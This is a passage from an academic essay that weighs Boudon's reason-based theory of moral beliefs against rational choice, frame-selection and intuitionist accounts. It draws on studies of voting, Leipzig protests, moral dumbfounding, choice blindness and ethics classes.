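On the wide version, for example, a voter with no hope of deciding the election may still vote because she would feel guilty otherwise.

Boudon had also broadened the theory. In *The Bounded Rationality Theory, the Rational Choice Theory or the Methodological Individualism*, he calls it very useful but not general, and drops some of its postulates to reach a general model. According to Opp, Boudon listed six postulates. He kept the postulates that social phenomena result from individual actions, that an observer can in principle understand those actions, and that reasons cause them. He thought it only sometimes true that people's reasons concern the consequences of their actions, that people care mainly about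 the consequences for themselves, and that they choose the action with the most favourable balance of costs and benefits.

Like Boudon, Opp drops the assumption of self-interest. He still explains moral beliefs by their consequences, but only by counting a clear conscience as a consequence. So the two mainly disagree about whether people maximise anything when they form a moral belief.

### The benefits of believing

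Psychologists use value-expectancy theory to explain actions. A person considers the consequences of each option, multiplies the value of each consequence by its probability, and adds up the results. Opp extends this to beliefs. The subjective expected utility (SEU) of holding a belief is

SEU = p₁U₁ + p₂U₂ + p₃U₃ + …

where each U is the value of a consequence to the believer and each p is how likely he thinks it is if he holds the belief. He makes the same calculation for not holding it, and the option with the higher total wins.

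For the rain ritual, Opp lists four consequences but gives no numbers. Suppose they are these:

| Consequence | Value | Probability if he believes | Probability if he does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| He agrees with his friends | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| His opinion fits his religion | 5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| His opinion fits his observation that rain follows the ritual | 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The ritual moves the gods to send rain | 6 | 0.5 | 0 |

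Believing scores 10 + 4.5 + 4 + 3 = 21.5, and not believing scores 0 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so he believes. Suppose all his friends become sceptics. The 10 points for agreeing with them now count toward not believing, so believing scores 11.5 and not believing scores 13. He should now give up the belief, although he has learned nothing new about rain.

The last row does not really belong in the table. If the ritual persuades the gods to send rain, the rain is a consequence of performing the ritual, and a man who danced without believing might get it too.

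Opp's equation for a moral belief is much shorter. Someone who accepts a general norm of fair rewards, and thinks it implies that miners should earn more than soldiers, gets some utility from accepting that implication. The probability in the equation is how sure she is that the norm has that implication. But the equation only adds a feeling of satisfaction to Boudon's explanation.

Opp's other candidate is balance theory, according to which people try to escape uncomfortable combinations of attitudes. It represents each combination as a triangle linking two people and a belief. Each side is positive or negative, depending on whether the first person likes the second and whether each of them accepts the belief. The triangle is balanced if all three sides are positive or exactly two are negative, and unbalanced if exactly one is negative. Suppose Anna likes Ben, but he thinks shoplifting from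 supermarkets is fine and she thinks it is wrong. One side is negative, so the theory predicts that she will change whichever is weaker, her opinion or her liking for Ben. If she already dislikes Ben, two sides are negative, so the triangle is balanced and she can disagree with him comfortably.

Opp also draws a triangle with a general norm in place of the friend. A person who accepts the general norm and sees that it implies a particular one will be uncomfortable if she rejects the particular one. He counts avoiding this discomfort as maximising utility, because balance is pleasant and changing one's attitudes is costly.

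### Could anything refute the wide theory?

If a clear conscience and a love of fairness count as benefits, a woman maximises her utility whether she votes or stays at home. Demeulenaere objects that "people maximise their benefit" then tends to become a tautology, since any choice is by definition an attempt to maximise satisfaction. He adds that rational choice theorists often allow preferences to differ between people and then reason as if everyone had the same costs and benefits.

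Opp answers that researchers must find out empirically what people want and may not infer it from the act they are trying to explain. This is a good answer, and it can make particular explanations testable. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo separate respect for rules from outside incentives, social expectations and concern for others. In their baseline experiments, between 55% and 70% of participants obeyed an arbitrary rule that cost them money, although they were alone and anonymous and breaking it hurt nobody. Outside incentives and concern for others can hardly explain their obedience.

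A wide theorist can call this respect for rules a preference, but saying that people maximised their utility adds nothing to the experiment's explanation of why they obeyed. The same is true of the absolutists who liked a peace deal less when it came with a billion dollars a year. The wide theory can accommodate them if they saw the money as an insult and so valued it negatively. To predict their reaction, though, we would need to know beforehand that the money would insult them, and we can't infer that from the principle that people do what seems best to them.

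Opp makes a similar argument about the clerks in Mills's office. He says that removing the unequal desks would make them better off in their own judgment, and that Boudon therefore implicitly assumes they maximise utility. But a clerk feels better when the desks are equal because she thinks the inequality is unjust. Her relief depends on the moral belief, so it cannot explain why she holds it.

The wide principle is therefore no easier to refute than Boudon's. Both become testable only when someone specifies the motives in advance.

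### The wrong kind of reason

The benefits of holding a belief raise a different problem. Pamela Hieronymi's *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (2005) distinguishes considerations that bear on whether something is true from those that bear on whether it would be good to believe it. If a butler is suspected of a crime, an eyewitness report bears on whether he committed it, while his offer of €1,000 to anyone who believes him innocent bears only on whether it would be good to believe that.

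The same distinction applies to other attitudes. In *The Strike of the Demon* (2004), Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen discuss a demon who threatens to punish people unless they admire him. The threat gives people a reason to want to admire him, but it doesn't make him admirable.

If Anna's friends will drop her unless she approves of shoplifting, she has a reason to wish she approved of it and an excellent reason to say she does, but she has learned nothing about whether shoplifting is wrong. Opp proposes widening the word "reason" so that keeping a friendship counts as a good reason to adopt a belief. This would erase Boudon's distinction between valid reasons and merely convenient ones.

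It would also make the theory psychologically odd. Bernard Williams argued in *Deciding to Believe* (1973) that people cannot believe things at will, because to believe something is to take it to be true. For example, someone offered a prize for believing that the number of stars is even could not simply decide to believe it. People might take a pill or join a sect in the hope of acquiring a belief, as Pascal advised doubters to go to mass, but they must still come to see it as true by some means other than deciding to.

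Opp asks why people who find modern science convincing give up their belief in rain rituals instead of keeping both beliefs. He answers that contradictions are unpleasant, that their friends will think them feeble-minded, and that the time spent on rituals is better spent on irrigation. But someone convinced that rituals do not bring rain has already stopped believing that they do, so these costs have no further decision to influence.

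Some philosophers deny that such reasons are of the wrong kind. In *No Exception for Belief* (2017), Susanna Rinard argues that the same standards should apply to belief as to action, so practical benefits can be genuine reasons for believing something. If she is right, Anna might be justified, for the sake of her friends, in approving of shoplifting. It would not follow that people can usually knowingly form beliefs for their practical benefits.

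### Benefits that people do not notice

In Opp's theory, people can hold a belief for its benefits without knowing that they do. Anna may find arguments for shoplifting more persuasive when Ben makes them, or stop looking for objections once she agrees with him. She would sincerely say that supermarkets overcharge the poor, and never suspect that her affection for Ben had influenced her view. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda concluded from many experiments that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can find seemingly reasonable justifications for them.

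This is Opp's best reply, and Boudon cannot dismiss it by pointing out that indignation does not feel like self-interest. But the equation now describes influences Anna is unaware of, instead of a choice she makes between two beliefs. If Kunda is right that people need a justification, Boudon's reasons still limit what Anna can come to believe. Her friendship may explain why she noticed the argument about overcharging, while the argument explains why she can accept the conclusion.

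People's agreement with their friends does not show which influence caused it, because a friend's opinion can also be evidence. If ten sensible people think that a wage is unfair, they may have noticed something. A more informative test would compare a well-liked friend who knows nothing about the subject with a disliked expert. Balance theory predicts that people will move towards the friend and away from the expert. If people instead believe what they see the strongest reasons to believe, they should usually side with the expert.

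### Rewriting duties as outcomes

Philosophers use a strategy similar to Opp's, called consequentialising. They take a moral theory that does not seem to be about consequences, identify the acts it forbids, and rank outcomes so that those acts always have worse outcomes than the acts it permits.

Consequentialism can accommodate the view that one must not kill an innocent person even to stop five other people from each committing a murder, if it ranks outcomes from the agent's own position. Ordinary consequentialism seems to favour the killing, since one murder is better than five. But the agent's own ranking can place a world in which she commits one murder below a world in which others commit five, so she does what is best by that ranking when she refuses to kill. James Dreier suggested in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993) that one can represent any moral theory this way, and Douglas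 Portmore developed the idea in *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007). Riker and Ordeshook's voting formula similarly turns a duty into a benefit by counting the satisfaction of doing it.

Campbell Brown, in *Consequentialize This* (2011), argues that the method has limits. If it worked for every theory, consequentialism would rule nothing out. He defines consequentialism precisely and shows that some theories do not fit the definition. It requires a single ranking for everybody, which excludes the murder example, where each person ranks her own murders lowest. It also rules out genuine moral dilemmas, in which whatever a person does is wrong. If a mother can save only one of her two children, some theories imply that she acts wrongly whichever she saves. But if the two outcomes are ranked, at least one is no worse than the other, so it is permissible to bring that one about.

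The economist Amartya Sen showed that an outcome can include how it came about. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he describes a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host led him to the most comfortable chair but would not rush to take it himself. He ends up in the same chair either way. Sen calls his being in the chair the culmination outcome, and the comprehensive outcome also includes how he got there. Similarly, one of Mills's clerks might accept that a colleague has the desk by the window if they drew lots for it, but be furious if the supervisor gave it to a favourite.

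Sen's distinction makes a consequentialist theory of such judgements more believable and weakens Boudon's claim that people have reasons unconnected with any consequences. If "she got the desk through favouritism" is part of the outcome, the clerk's objection is about an outcome. But a sociologist explaining why the clerk ranks that outcome so low must still mention the unfairness, because the ranking only records the clerk's verdicts. Portmore accepts that two theories can classify every act the same way and still differ about what makes the acts right or wrong.

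Two people can also rank options the same way for different reasons. One guest leaves the best chair free out of consideration for the others, and another because he fears looking greedy. If they knew that nobody would find out, perhaps only the second would take it.

### Does a firm norm stop people from calculating?

The wide theory is easier to test against a rival that makes different predictions. The sociologist Hartmut Esser developed such a rival, the model of frame selection, and applied it to norms in a volume on Boudon's work (Esser 2009, in *Rationality and commitment*).

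Kroneberg's *The definition of the situation and variable rationality* sets out the model in three steps. A person first defines the situation, or selects a "frame", then activates a programme of behaviour that suits it, called a "script", and finally selects an action. On election day, a woman may see the situation as one that calls for good citizenship, recall that good citizens vote, and go to the polling station. At each step, a person may respond spontaneously or reflect and calculate. If the norm of voting is firm enough and the situation clearly calls for it, the woman votes without calculating, so the weather and the closeness of the race don't affect her decision.

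In a simple version of the wide theory, a voter adds duty to the other benefits of voting. A longer walk to the polling station should then make voting less attractive to everyone by about the same amount. This is hard to see in raw turnout figures. If duty is worth €50 to one voter and €8 to another, raising the cost of voting from €5 to €10 will keep only the second at home, even though both weigh the cost against the benefit. So a researcher has to estimate how incentives affect people's underlying inclination to vote, not just whether they vote.

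Kroneberg (2009), in *Das Modell der Frame-Selektion*, tried to do this with a survey in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia and Blais and Young's data on Canadian students. He measured how firmly people held the norm of voting, partly by asking whether they would feel guilty if they abstained. He estimated eleven effects of incentives, such as the costs of voting, how much the result mattered to people, and whether they identified with a party. Among people who held the norm only weakly, eight of the eleven were statistically significant, some by a lenient standard, but none were significant among those who held it most firmly.

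Going from the lowest to the highest perceived cost divided the odds of voting by about 45 for a student with a weak norm, but only roughly halved them for a student with the strongest norm. Kroneberg also found no sign that people weighed the benefit of victory by their chance of influencing the result, which the narrow theory requires them to do.

These results fit the model, although the estimated effect still halves the odds. The estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be several times larger or zero. The surveys also cannot rule out that people who vote for other reasons come to think of themselves as dutiful, though Kroneberg considers this unlikely.

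Voting also takes little effort, and people may not bother to calculate when so little is at stake. People who hid Jews from the Nazis often risked their own lives and their families' lives. Kroneberg reports estimates of between 50,000 and 500,000 rescuers in Europe, where the Nazis murdered about six million Jews. In *Norms or Rationality?*, Kroneberg, Stocké and Yaish (2006) found that people with strong norms of helping disregarded the risk when they decided whether to help.

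If this is right, people can set aside even the danger of death. But researchers had to ask about the danger long after the war, and they could not interview rescuers whom the Nazis had killed. Kroneberg's later analysis lacked information about perceived risk for many people, so he had to estimate it statistically.

A firm norm also differs from a strong reason. In the 2006 study, families with high educational aspirations similarly disregarded a child's prospects of completing a demanding school, but such an ambition need not be a moral conviction. *Jewish Rescue in Holland and France during the Second World War*, which analyses rescue as a collective action problem, found two broad sets of motives among 174 rescuers. Some acted on material, religious and social norms, and others on ideas of social justice. Someone who hides a neighbour because her church expects it and someone who does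 so because she thinks persecution is unjust may both ignore the danger.

### Fear in Leipzig

Opp, in *Do Norms Dominate Interests?*, argues that rational choice theory can also explain why people with strong norms ignore incentives. Deliberating takes effort, and people don't need to do it when one motive clearly outweighs the others. On this view, a strong enough norm or interest can crowd out the other. His example is the rescue of Jews, where he says following the norm was worth far more to most people than their own safety. He can only mean most rescuers, since hardly anyone else helped, and it would be circular to infer what they valued from the fact that they helped.

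His test is better than his example. In autumn 1990 he surveyed Leipzig residents about the previous year's protests against the East German government. Many had feared that the security forces would crush the demonstration of 9 October 1989. He asked whether they thought people had a duty to protest, how likely they had thought they were to be arrested, injured or otherwise punished, and how bad that would have been. The model of frame selection predicts that fear of punishment did not affect whether people who felt the duty most strongly protested.

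Expected repression did affect the people with the strongest sense of duty. Among these 145 people, each extra point on a 0-to-2.4 scale of expected repression went with 0.38 points less protest on a four-point scale. This is more striking because several of the questions about the duty to protest were about whether people should take part despite the risk.

A defender of the model could answer that these people did not hold the norm firmly enough. The average score for it was only 2.9 out of 5, so some of the top tenth probably scored well below the maximum. Protesters also had days to talk it over with friends, which would have encouraged them to weigh costs and benefits. But if the defender defines any norm that people abandon out of fear as not firmly held, the model is no more testable than the wide theory.

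The result is hard for Opp to explain too, since he also expects a strong norm to weaken the influence of other motives. Across the whole representative sample, an extra point of expected repression was associated with only 0.06 points less protest, too little to distinguish from chance. Fear seems to have deterred people more if they felt a duty to protest, perhaps because the others would have stayed at home anyway.

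### A reason that survived an argument

None of these tests distinguishes a norm that people hold for reasons from one they follow out of habit. Kroneberg looked for that difference in Blais and Young's experiment. He expected the talk on the paradox of voting to discourage students who voted out of habit, but not those who had a reason for thinking they should vote. His sign of such a reason was strong agreement that democracy can survive only if the great majority of citizens vote.

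He looked at students who had voted in a referendum the year before. Among those who did not consistently hold this belief, the talk reduced the estimated probability of voting by 26 percentage points. Among those who held it both before and after the talk, the estimated probability rose from 83% to nearly 100%. Neither value-expectancy theory nor balance theory gives an obvious reason why an argument against voting would make anyone more likely to vote. Boudon could say that the talk made these students think about their reasons and find them good.

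One weakness of this comparison is that Kroneberg selected the second group partly by what the students believed after the talk. If the talk persuaded less committed students to give up the belief, they dropped out of the group, and those who remained would have been more likely to vote anyway. This selection could explain part of the difference, since about 70% of the believers who heard the talk kept the belief, compared with 76% of those who did not.

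The students' reason was also about consequences. They thought democracy would collapse if most people stayed at home. This is the same universalising thought that predicted many people's verdicts on fishing and queue-jumping. If Kroneberg's result holds up, it is evidence that reasons can sustain a moral belief against an appeal to self-interest, but a rule utilitarian could accept these particular reasons.

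## Do the reasons people give cause their moral judgements?

Some of Blais and Young's students still believed in a duty to vote after hearing an argument against it, and they could explain why. But people can give a reason that doesn't influence what they believe. The superstitious lawyer in Lehrer's story knew a sound argument for his client's innocence, but he believed his client was innocent only because of a card reading.

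Suppose the woman on the platform says that theft is wrong because thieves take a reward without contributing anything. This reason may have caused her judgement. Or she may have learned from her parents that theft is wrong but now believe it because of this reason, so that she would change her mind if the argument stopped convincing her. Or she may give the reason but would keep her judgement even if the argument stopped convincing her. She would give a pollster the same answer in all three cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find out how she came to the judgement, or remove the reason and see whether she still thinks theft is wrong.

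Boudon's theory requires that reasons cause or sustain most moral beliefs. His opponents think that upbringing, evolution or quick intuition produces these beliefs, and that the reasons people give mostly play no causal role.

### Upbringing

Boudon cited *Anti Anti-Relativism* (1984), an article by the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, as an example of the theory that people absorb their morals from their culture. Geertz was mainly attacking the critics of relativism, so Boudon was using him to stand for a broader school. Boudon objected that the theory treats political corruption as bad manners and can hardly explain why moral opinions drift in one direction over a long time.

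Research on children supports the complaint about manners. In 1980 the developmental psychologists Donna Weston and Elliot Turiel told children aged 5 to 11 about a school that let its pupils undress in the playground and another that let them hit each other. Most children thought a school could allow undressing, but not hitting. In 2014 Audun Dahl and a colleague found that even preschoolers give different reasons for different rules. The children tended to say hitting is bad because it hurts someone, and spilling things is bad because it makes a mess.

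Parents forbid both hitting and undressing in public, so a child who only absorbed prohibitions should treat the two the same way. But parents usually also explain their rules. When a father asks his son how he would like to be hit, he teaches a reason along with the rule, so the boy's judgement can come from both his upbringing and the reason. The children's answers also don't show whether the reason came before the judgement. A child may recoil from hitting because she has seen other children cry, and learn to put this into words later.

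In an essay on his own career, Boudon (2014) argued more generally that explanations based on the "hidden forces" of socialisation are circular, because social scientists can confirm that these forces exist only through the effects they attribute to them. This criticism is unfair when applied to upbringing, since researchers can record what parents tell their children at home.

### Evolution

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Moral Sense* (1993) that sympathy, fairness, self-control and a sense of duty belong to human nature, and that cultures add their own variations. Passengers often watch an attack in the metro without helping, which seems to contradict this. But in Boudon's retelling, a victim is more likely to get help when there are few other passengers, which suggests that people in a crowd hesitate to come forward, not that they have no sympathy.

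Michael Ruse traces the moral sense to its reproductive benefits. He asked why, if morality exists for the sake of reproduction, nobody experiences it that way. He answered that feeling certain about morality also helps people to reproduce, so selection favoured that feeling too.

Boudon compared this with the neo-Marxist idea of "false consciousness", that people attribute their beliefs to illusory reasons and cannot see the social forces that determine them. He found neither idea credible. The comparison does not refute Ruse, though, because people are often wrong about the causes of their feelings. Boudon's objection about television presenters' pay is better, but it counts against Ruse more than Wilson, who expected culture to explain much of the detail.

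An evolved sense of fairness could explain where the moral premises in Boudon's systems of reasons come from. If asked repeatedly why equal contributions deserve equal rewards, the clerks in Mills's office would eventually run out of answers. Perhaps they accept the premise because human beings evolved to find it obvious. If so, evolution would explain why they care about fairness, but they would still object to one woman's desk because of their reasons.

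### Judging first and reasoning afterwards

In *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed instead that moral reasoning does not cause moral judgement. In his model, a person who hears about an act feels at once that it is wrong and looks for reasons afterwards, mainly to persuade other people. One person's argument can change another's mind by giving them a new intuition, but people seldom reason themselves out of a judgement in private. The intuition may come from upbringing, evolution or both.

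The most famous evidence on this question comes from a departmental report, *Moral dumbfounding*. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) told 31 American students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex while travelling in France. The siblings use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer then argued against anyone who disapproved. If students mentioned inbreeding, the interviewer pointed to the contraception, and if they feared that the two would suffer, the interviewer replied that nobody had come to harm. Many students ended up saying that they could not explain why it was wrong but just knew that it was.

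At the start, 20% of the students thought that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32% did, so only about four changed their minds. Björklund and colleagues called the state of the others "moral dumbfounding", which means stubbornly keeping a judgement while puzzled at having no reasons to support it. If the students had condemned the siblings because of the harm, they should have stopped once the interviewer had dealt with the harm.

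### Did the students believe the story?

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that the students never accepted that the act was harmless. They asked 24 other students to rate how believable they found parts of the story, on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, these students gave 83 to the claim that the siblings would keep the secret, 25 to the claim that their relationship would not suffer, and 20 to the claim that nobody would suffer any bad consequences.

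They then repeated the interview with 28 students. Twenty-one disapproved, and none of them changed their minds. Fifteen said they had no strong reason but felt the act was wrong, so they looked dumbfounded. Yet all 21 still doubted that the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all 17 admitted that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured or had thought they must answer as if the act were harmless.

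In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who really had no reason to disapprove. Fourteen accepted both that the siblings had harmed nobody and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of them had condemned the siblings anyway. When interviewers showed these four the inconsistency, one woman withdrew her judgement, another gave up the principle, and a man said he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one of the 53 students dumbfounded.

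The figure of one in 53 makes dumbfounding look rarer than it is, because it includes students who approved of the act and so had nothing to defend. Another result from the same study supports Boudon more, since students with a reason to condemn the siblings were far more likely to do so. Four of the 14 students who saw no harm and accepted the principle disapproved, compared with 32 of the other 39 (my count from the reported percentages).

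But the researchers asked the students to judge the act first and asked about harm four weeks later. Some students may have decided that the act was wrong and then concluded that it must be harmful. Experiments by the psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues suggest that people quickly infer harm when they think an act is wrong, and Royzman and colleagues accept that this may have happened here. If so, the belief in harm did not cause the judgement, though it may have helped to sustain it.

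McHugh, McGann and colleagues object in *Reasons or rationalizations* that agreeing with a reason does not show that it guided the person who agrees. In their example, Pat does not want to go swimming because changing and drying himself is too much effort. His friend adds that a surfing competition is on, so the place will be crowded. "Yeah exactly!" says Pat, although the crowd had nothing to do with his decision.

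McHugh and colleagues gave the story of Julie and Mark to 110 people, and 20 were dumbfounded, choosing the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". When the researchers excluded everyone who endorsed one of the reasons listed by Royzman and colleagues, no dumbfounded people remained. When they excluded only those who had both endorsed a reason and mentioned it in their own words, eight of the remaining 52 were dumbfounded. Of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong with the act, 12 had endorsed a reason for condemning it, so endorsing a reason is evidently weak evidence that it affects a person's judgement.

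Their own criterion makes the opposite error, because it can count people as dumbfounded when they have a reason but fail to write it down. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* also list findings of dumbfounding in China, India, the Middle East and North Africa, so it is not limited to American students. Still, 68 of the 110 people said they could give a reason. Dumbfounding seems to be real but much less common than the original interviews suggested.

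### Judging while distracted

Another way to test Haidt's hypothesis is to make reasoning harder and see whether judgements change. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023) did this in *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, giving some of their 1,686 participants an extra mental burden. These participants gave fewer reasons and were more often dumbfounded, but their judgements did not change. Haidt and Björklund had described the same result from a smaller, unpublished study.

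The experiment counts against the view that people work out an argument just before they judge, because distraction should then have changed some of the verdicts. But it leaves open whether earlier reasons shaped their beliefs. A person who already believes that incest damages families can judge Julie and Mark without working anything out. Boudon never claimed that people deliberate on each occasion.

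### The risk of harm

A student who believes that Julie and Mark came to no harm may still have a reason to condemn them, because the two did not know beforehand that everything would turn out well. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, point out that people similarly blame a drunk driver who gets home safely, because he might have killed someone.

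Stanley and colleagues changed the siblings to first cousins, so that fewer people would give the harshest possible rating, and asked participants how likely the act had been to cause harm and how wrong it was. The correlation between the two answers was 0.64. In a second group it was 0.61, while the correlation between disgust and wrongness was 0.80. The higher correlation for disgust favours Haidt's view, but correlations can't establish what causes the judgements.

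An experiment with 636 people gives better evidence about causes. Some read three ways the act could have done harm, such as the contraception failing. Others read three harmless changes to the story, such as a holiday in Switzerland instead of France. On a scale of wrongness from 1 to 7, those who had read about possible harms rated the act 5.04 on average, and the others rated it 4.57. The difference was similar for a second story, about a laboratory assistant who cooks and eats a piece of a corpse (6.46 against 6.11).

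So thinking about a risk can make people judge more harshly, but the effect is small, and people condemned both acts without any reminder. The list of harms may also have made the stories more unpleasant, and Stanley and colleagues did not measure disgust in this experiment.

These replies to Haidt also support Boudon only in part, because most of the reasons they uncover are about consequences. Royzman and colleagues asked the students who thought it inherently wrong to break a moral norm why they thought so. In 71% of cases, the deeper reason they gave was that breaking norms has bad effects in general, which a rule utilitarian would also say.

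### Principles that people follow but cannot state

Studies of moral dumbfounding use a few shocking stories. Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser (2006) studied more ordinary moral distinctions in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*. They gave people pairs of cases that differed in one respect and asked those who judged the two cases differently to explain why.

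In one pair of cases, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a man can divert it onto a side track. In the first case, a heavy object on the side track will stop the trolley, but a bystander standing in front of the object will die. In the second, there is no object, and the bystander's body will stop the trolley. People tend to judge the second case more harshly, which suggests they follow the principle that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. Yet people identified this difference in only about a third of their explanations for pairs of this kind. They identified the relevant difference in about 80% of explanations when the pairs contrasted harming someone with letting harm happen, and in about 60% when the difference was physical contact with the victim. Some people who noticed the contact denied that it mattered morally.

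*Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) describes this sort of failure to explain strong convictions as a main reason for thinking that moral judgement is intuitive. But the results are mixed. Most people could state the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, so their judgements may well rest on it, though they might have noticed it only when asked to explain their judgements.

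### Are half-conscious reasons an answer?

Boudon could reply that people are only half conscious of their reasons. This fits much of the evidence. Many of Royzman's students had reasons but dropped them under questioning, and someone who has never had to defend the incest taboo may need more than a few minutes to explain why they think incest is wrong.

Boudon's account fits the trolley cases less well. He held that people can retrieve their reasons more or less easily, but most of Cushman's participants could not do so immediately after judging. Also, if physical contact influences people who deny that it is morally important, it causes their judgement but is not a strong reason, because they do not regard it as valid.

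The reply that reasons can be half-conscious also makes asking people a weak test of Boudon's theory, because their failure to give a reason no longer counts against it. Opp raised this problem for surveys, and it applies equally to Haidt's interviews. Boudon's theory is then open to his own charge of circularity. He rejected hidden forces because the only evidence for them was their supposed effects, and a half-conscious reason has the same problem if the only evidence for it is the judgement it is meant to explain.

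Researchers can avoid this circularity with two tests. The first is to change a premise and see whether the judgement changes, as it does in Cushman's pairs of scenarios. The second is to see whether the person accepts the reason as valid once she notices it, preferably without being given a list of reasons to choose from. For many people, the distinction between doing and allowing harm seems to pass both tests, but physical contact often fails the second because people don't accept it as a valid reason.

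### Arguments for opinions people never gave

An experiment in Sweden shows how easily people produce reasons on request. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a paper survey, including one about whether governments should be free to monitor e-mail and internet traffic. The survey was on a clipboard with a patch of glue on the back. When participants turned the page over, two of the statements stuck to the glue and came off, revealing statements with the opposite meaning. A person who had agreed that the state should forbid something now seemed to have agreed that it should permit it.

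The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers. In all, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversed statements as their own, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Psychologists call this failure to notice the reversal "choice blindness".

These people cannot have been reporting the reasons that led to their original answers. Some of them may have had no firm opinion, and there are respectable arguments on both sides of most of the issues. People were more likely to notice the trick when their first answer had been extreme, which suggests that it works best on weakly held views. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) similarly found that moral judgements can fully reverse when the task changes, and concluded that people sometimes construct them on the spot.

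Yet a made-up reason can apparently help to sustain a new opinion, even though it played no part in the old one. In later experiments on political opinions, published in 2018, Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and two colleagues measured people's views again after a week. Those who had accepted a false answer had moved towards it, and they had moved considerably further if the researchers had asked them to argue for it.

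### When the stated reason fails

If a reason sustains a belief, losing the reason should weaken the belief. Ellsworth and Ross applied this idea in a death penalty survey of about 500 people in northern California. They asked supporters, who mostly cited deterrence as their reason, to suppose that executions deterred murder no better than life imprisonment. Most said they would still support the death penalty.

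This was a hypothetical question, and people can be wrong about how evidence would affect them. An experiment that Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979 came closer to a real test. They showed 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents, one study that found a deterrent effect and another that found none. Both sides thought the study they agreed with was better, and both said they had become surer of their original view. Stanley later found, similarly, that people facing moral dilemmas rarely changed their decision after considering reasons against it, and often became more confident in it.

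So many supporters of the death penalty probably cited deterrence without basing their support on it, though they may still have had another reason, such as the belief that some criminals deserve to die. Removing one reason tests only that reason. Haidt's interviewer tried to remove every reason at once, so the result depends heavily on whether the students believed the story.

### Arguments that change opinions and meals

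Researchers can more easily give people a new reason than take away all their old ones. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article on its topic, had the option of watching a video, and then discussed the topic for 50 minutes. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that it is unethical to eat the meat of factory-farmed animals, compared with 29% of the others.

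The researchers also obtained receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among those who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among the others. The students who had studied meat changed both their beliefs and their purchases, and they had not chosen which arguments to read.

Haidt could answer that the video or the discussion gave students a new intuition. Being among classmates who disapprove of factory farming might also make someone embarrassed to order a burger. In a follow-up published in 2021, the same researchers had 730 students read an argument for vegetarianism and showed half of them a film with footage of factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no difference between those who saw the film and those who did not, so shocking pictures were not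 necessary. But all the students took part in discussions, so their classmates' influence may still explain the change.

More recent work suggests that reflecting on reasons one already has can matter too. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that people who thought about the reasons for their choices in moral dilemmas became more sensitive to moral norms, while their sensitivity to consequences did not change. This result fits Boudon's view and goes against the idea that people who reason about morality mostly add up costs and benefits. But a norm such as "do not kill" may be the easiest reason to put into words, and people who have just stated it may want to act consistently with it.

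This is good evidence that reasons can cause moral beliefs, at least when people meet a new argument about something they have not thought much about. It is weaker evidence about beliefs such as that theft is wrong, which most people hold long before anyone gives them an argument. It is more realistic to ask whether reasons sustain those beliefs, but the experiments have mostly tested this with incest and the death penalty, where people may be unusually hard to persuade.

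## Do different people and societies find the same moral reasons strong?

Schwitzgebel's students studied the same arguments about eating meat, and fewer than half accepted that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong. Boudon has to explain such disagreements because, in his theory, people see a reason as valid only if they think others ought to share it. He calls such reasons "transsubjective" in *Aux racines de la « bonne sociologie »* (2012). On this theory, two people who disagree about meat should each think the other is missing something.

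Boudon explains moral differences by saying that people reason in much the same way from different starting points. They may have different information. People who have never heard of laws of nature have no grounds for finding miracles odd, and Boudon says that people in the ancient Middle East accepted them as normal events. They may also disagree about what works. Following Durkheim, Boudon suggests that punishments have become milder over time because citizens prefer a lighter penalty once it seems as effective as a heavier one. Two societies could agree that nobody should suffer more than necessary to keep order, yet disagree about flogging because only one believes prison is enough.

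People's circumstances can also affect which reasons they find strong. Weber asked why the Pharisees, a religious party in ancient Judaea, believed that the soul is immortal while their rivals, the Sadducees, mostly did not. In Boudon's retelling, most Pharisees were traders who cared about fair exchange, and they welcomed the idea that the next life would correct the injustices of this one. The Sadducees supplied the political elite and had less reason to accept a strange idea from abroad. But wanting justice after death is no evidence that there is any. A Sadducee could have understood the wish and remained unconvinced, so this is a poor example of a reason that believers expect everyone to share.

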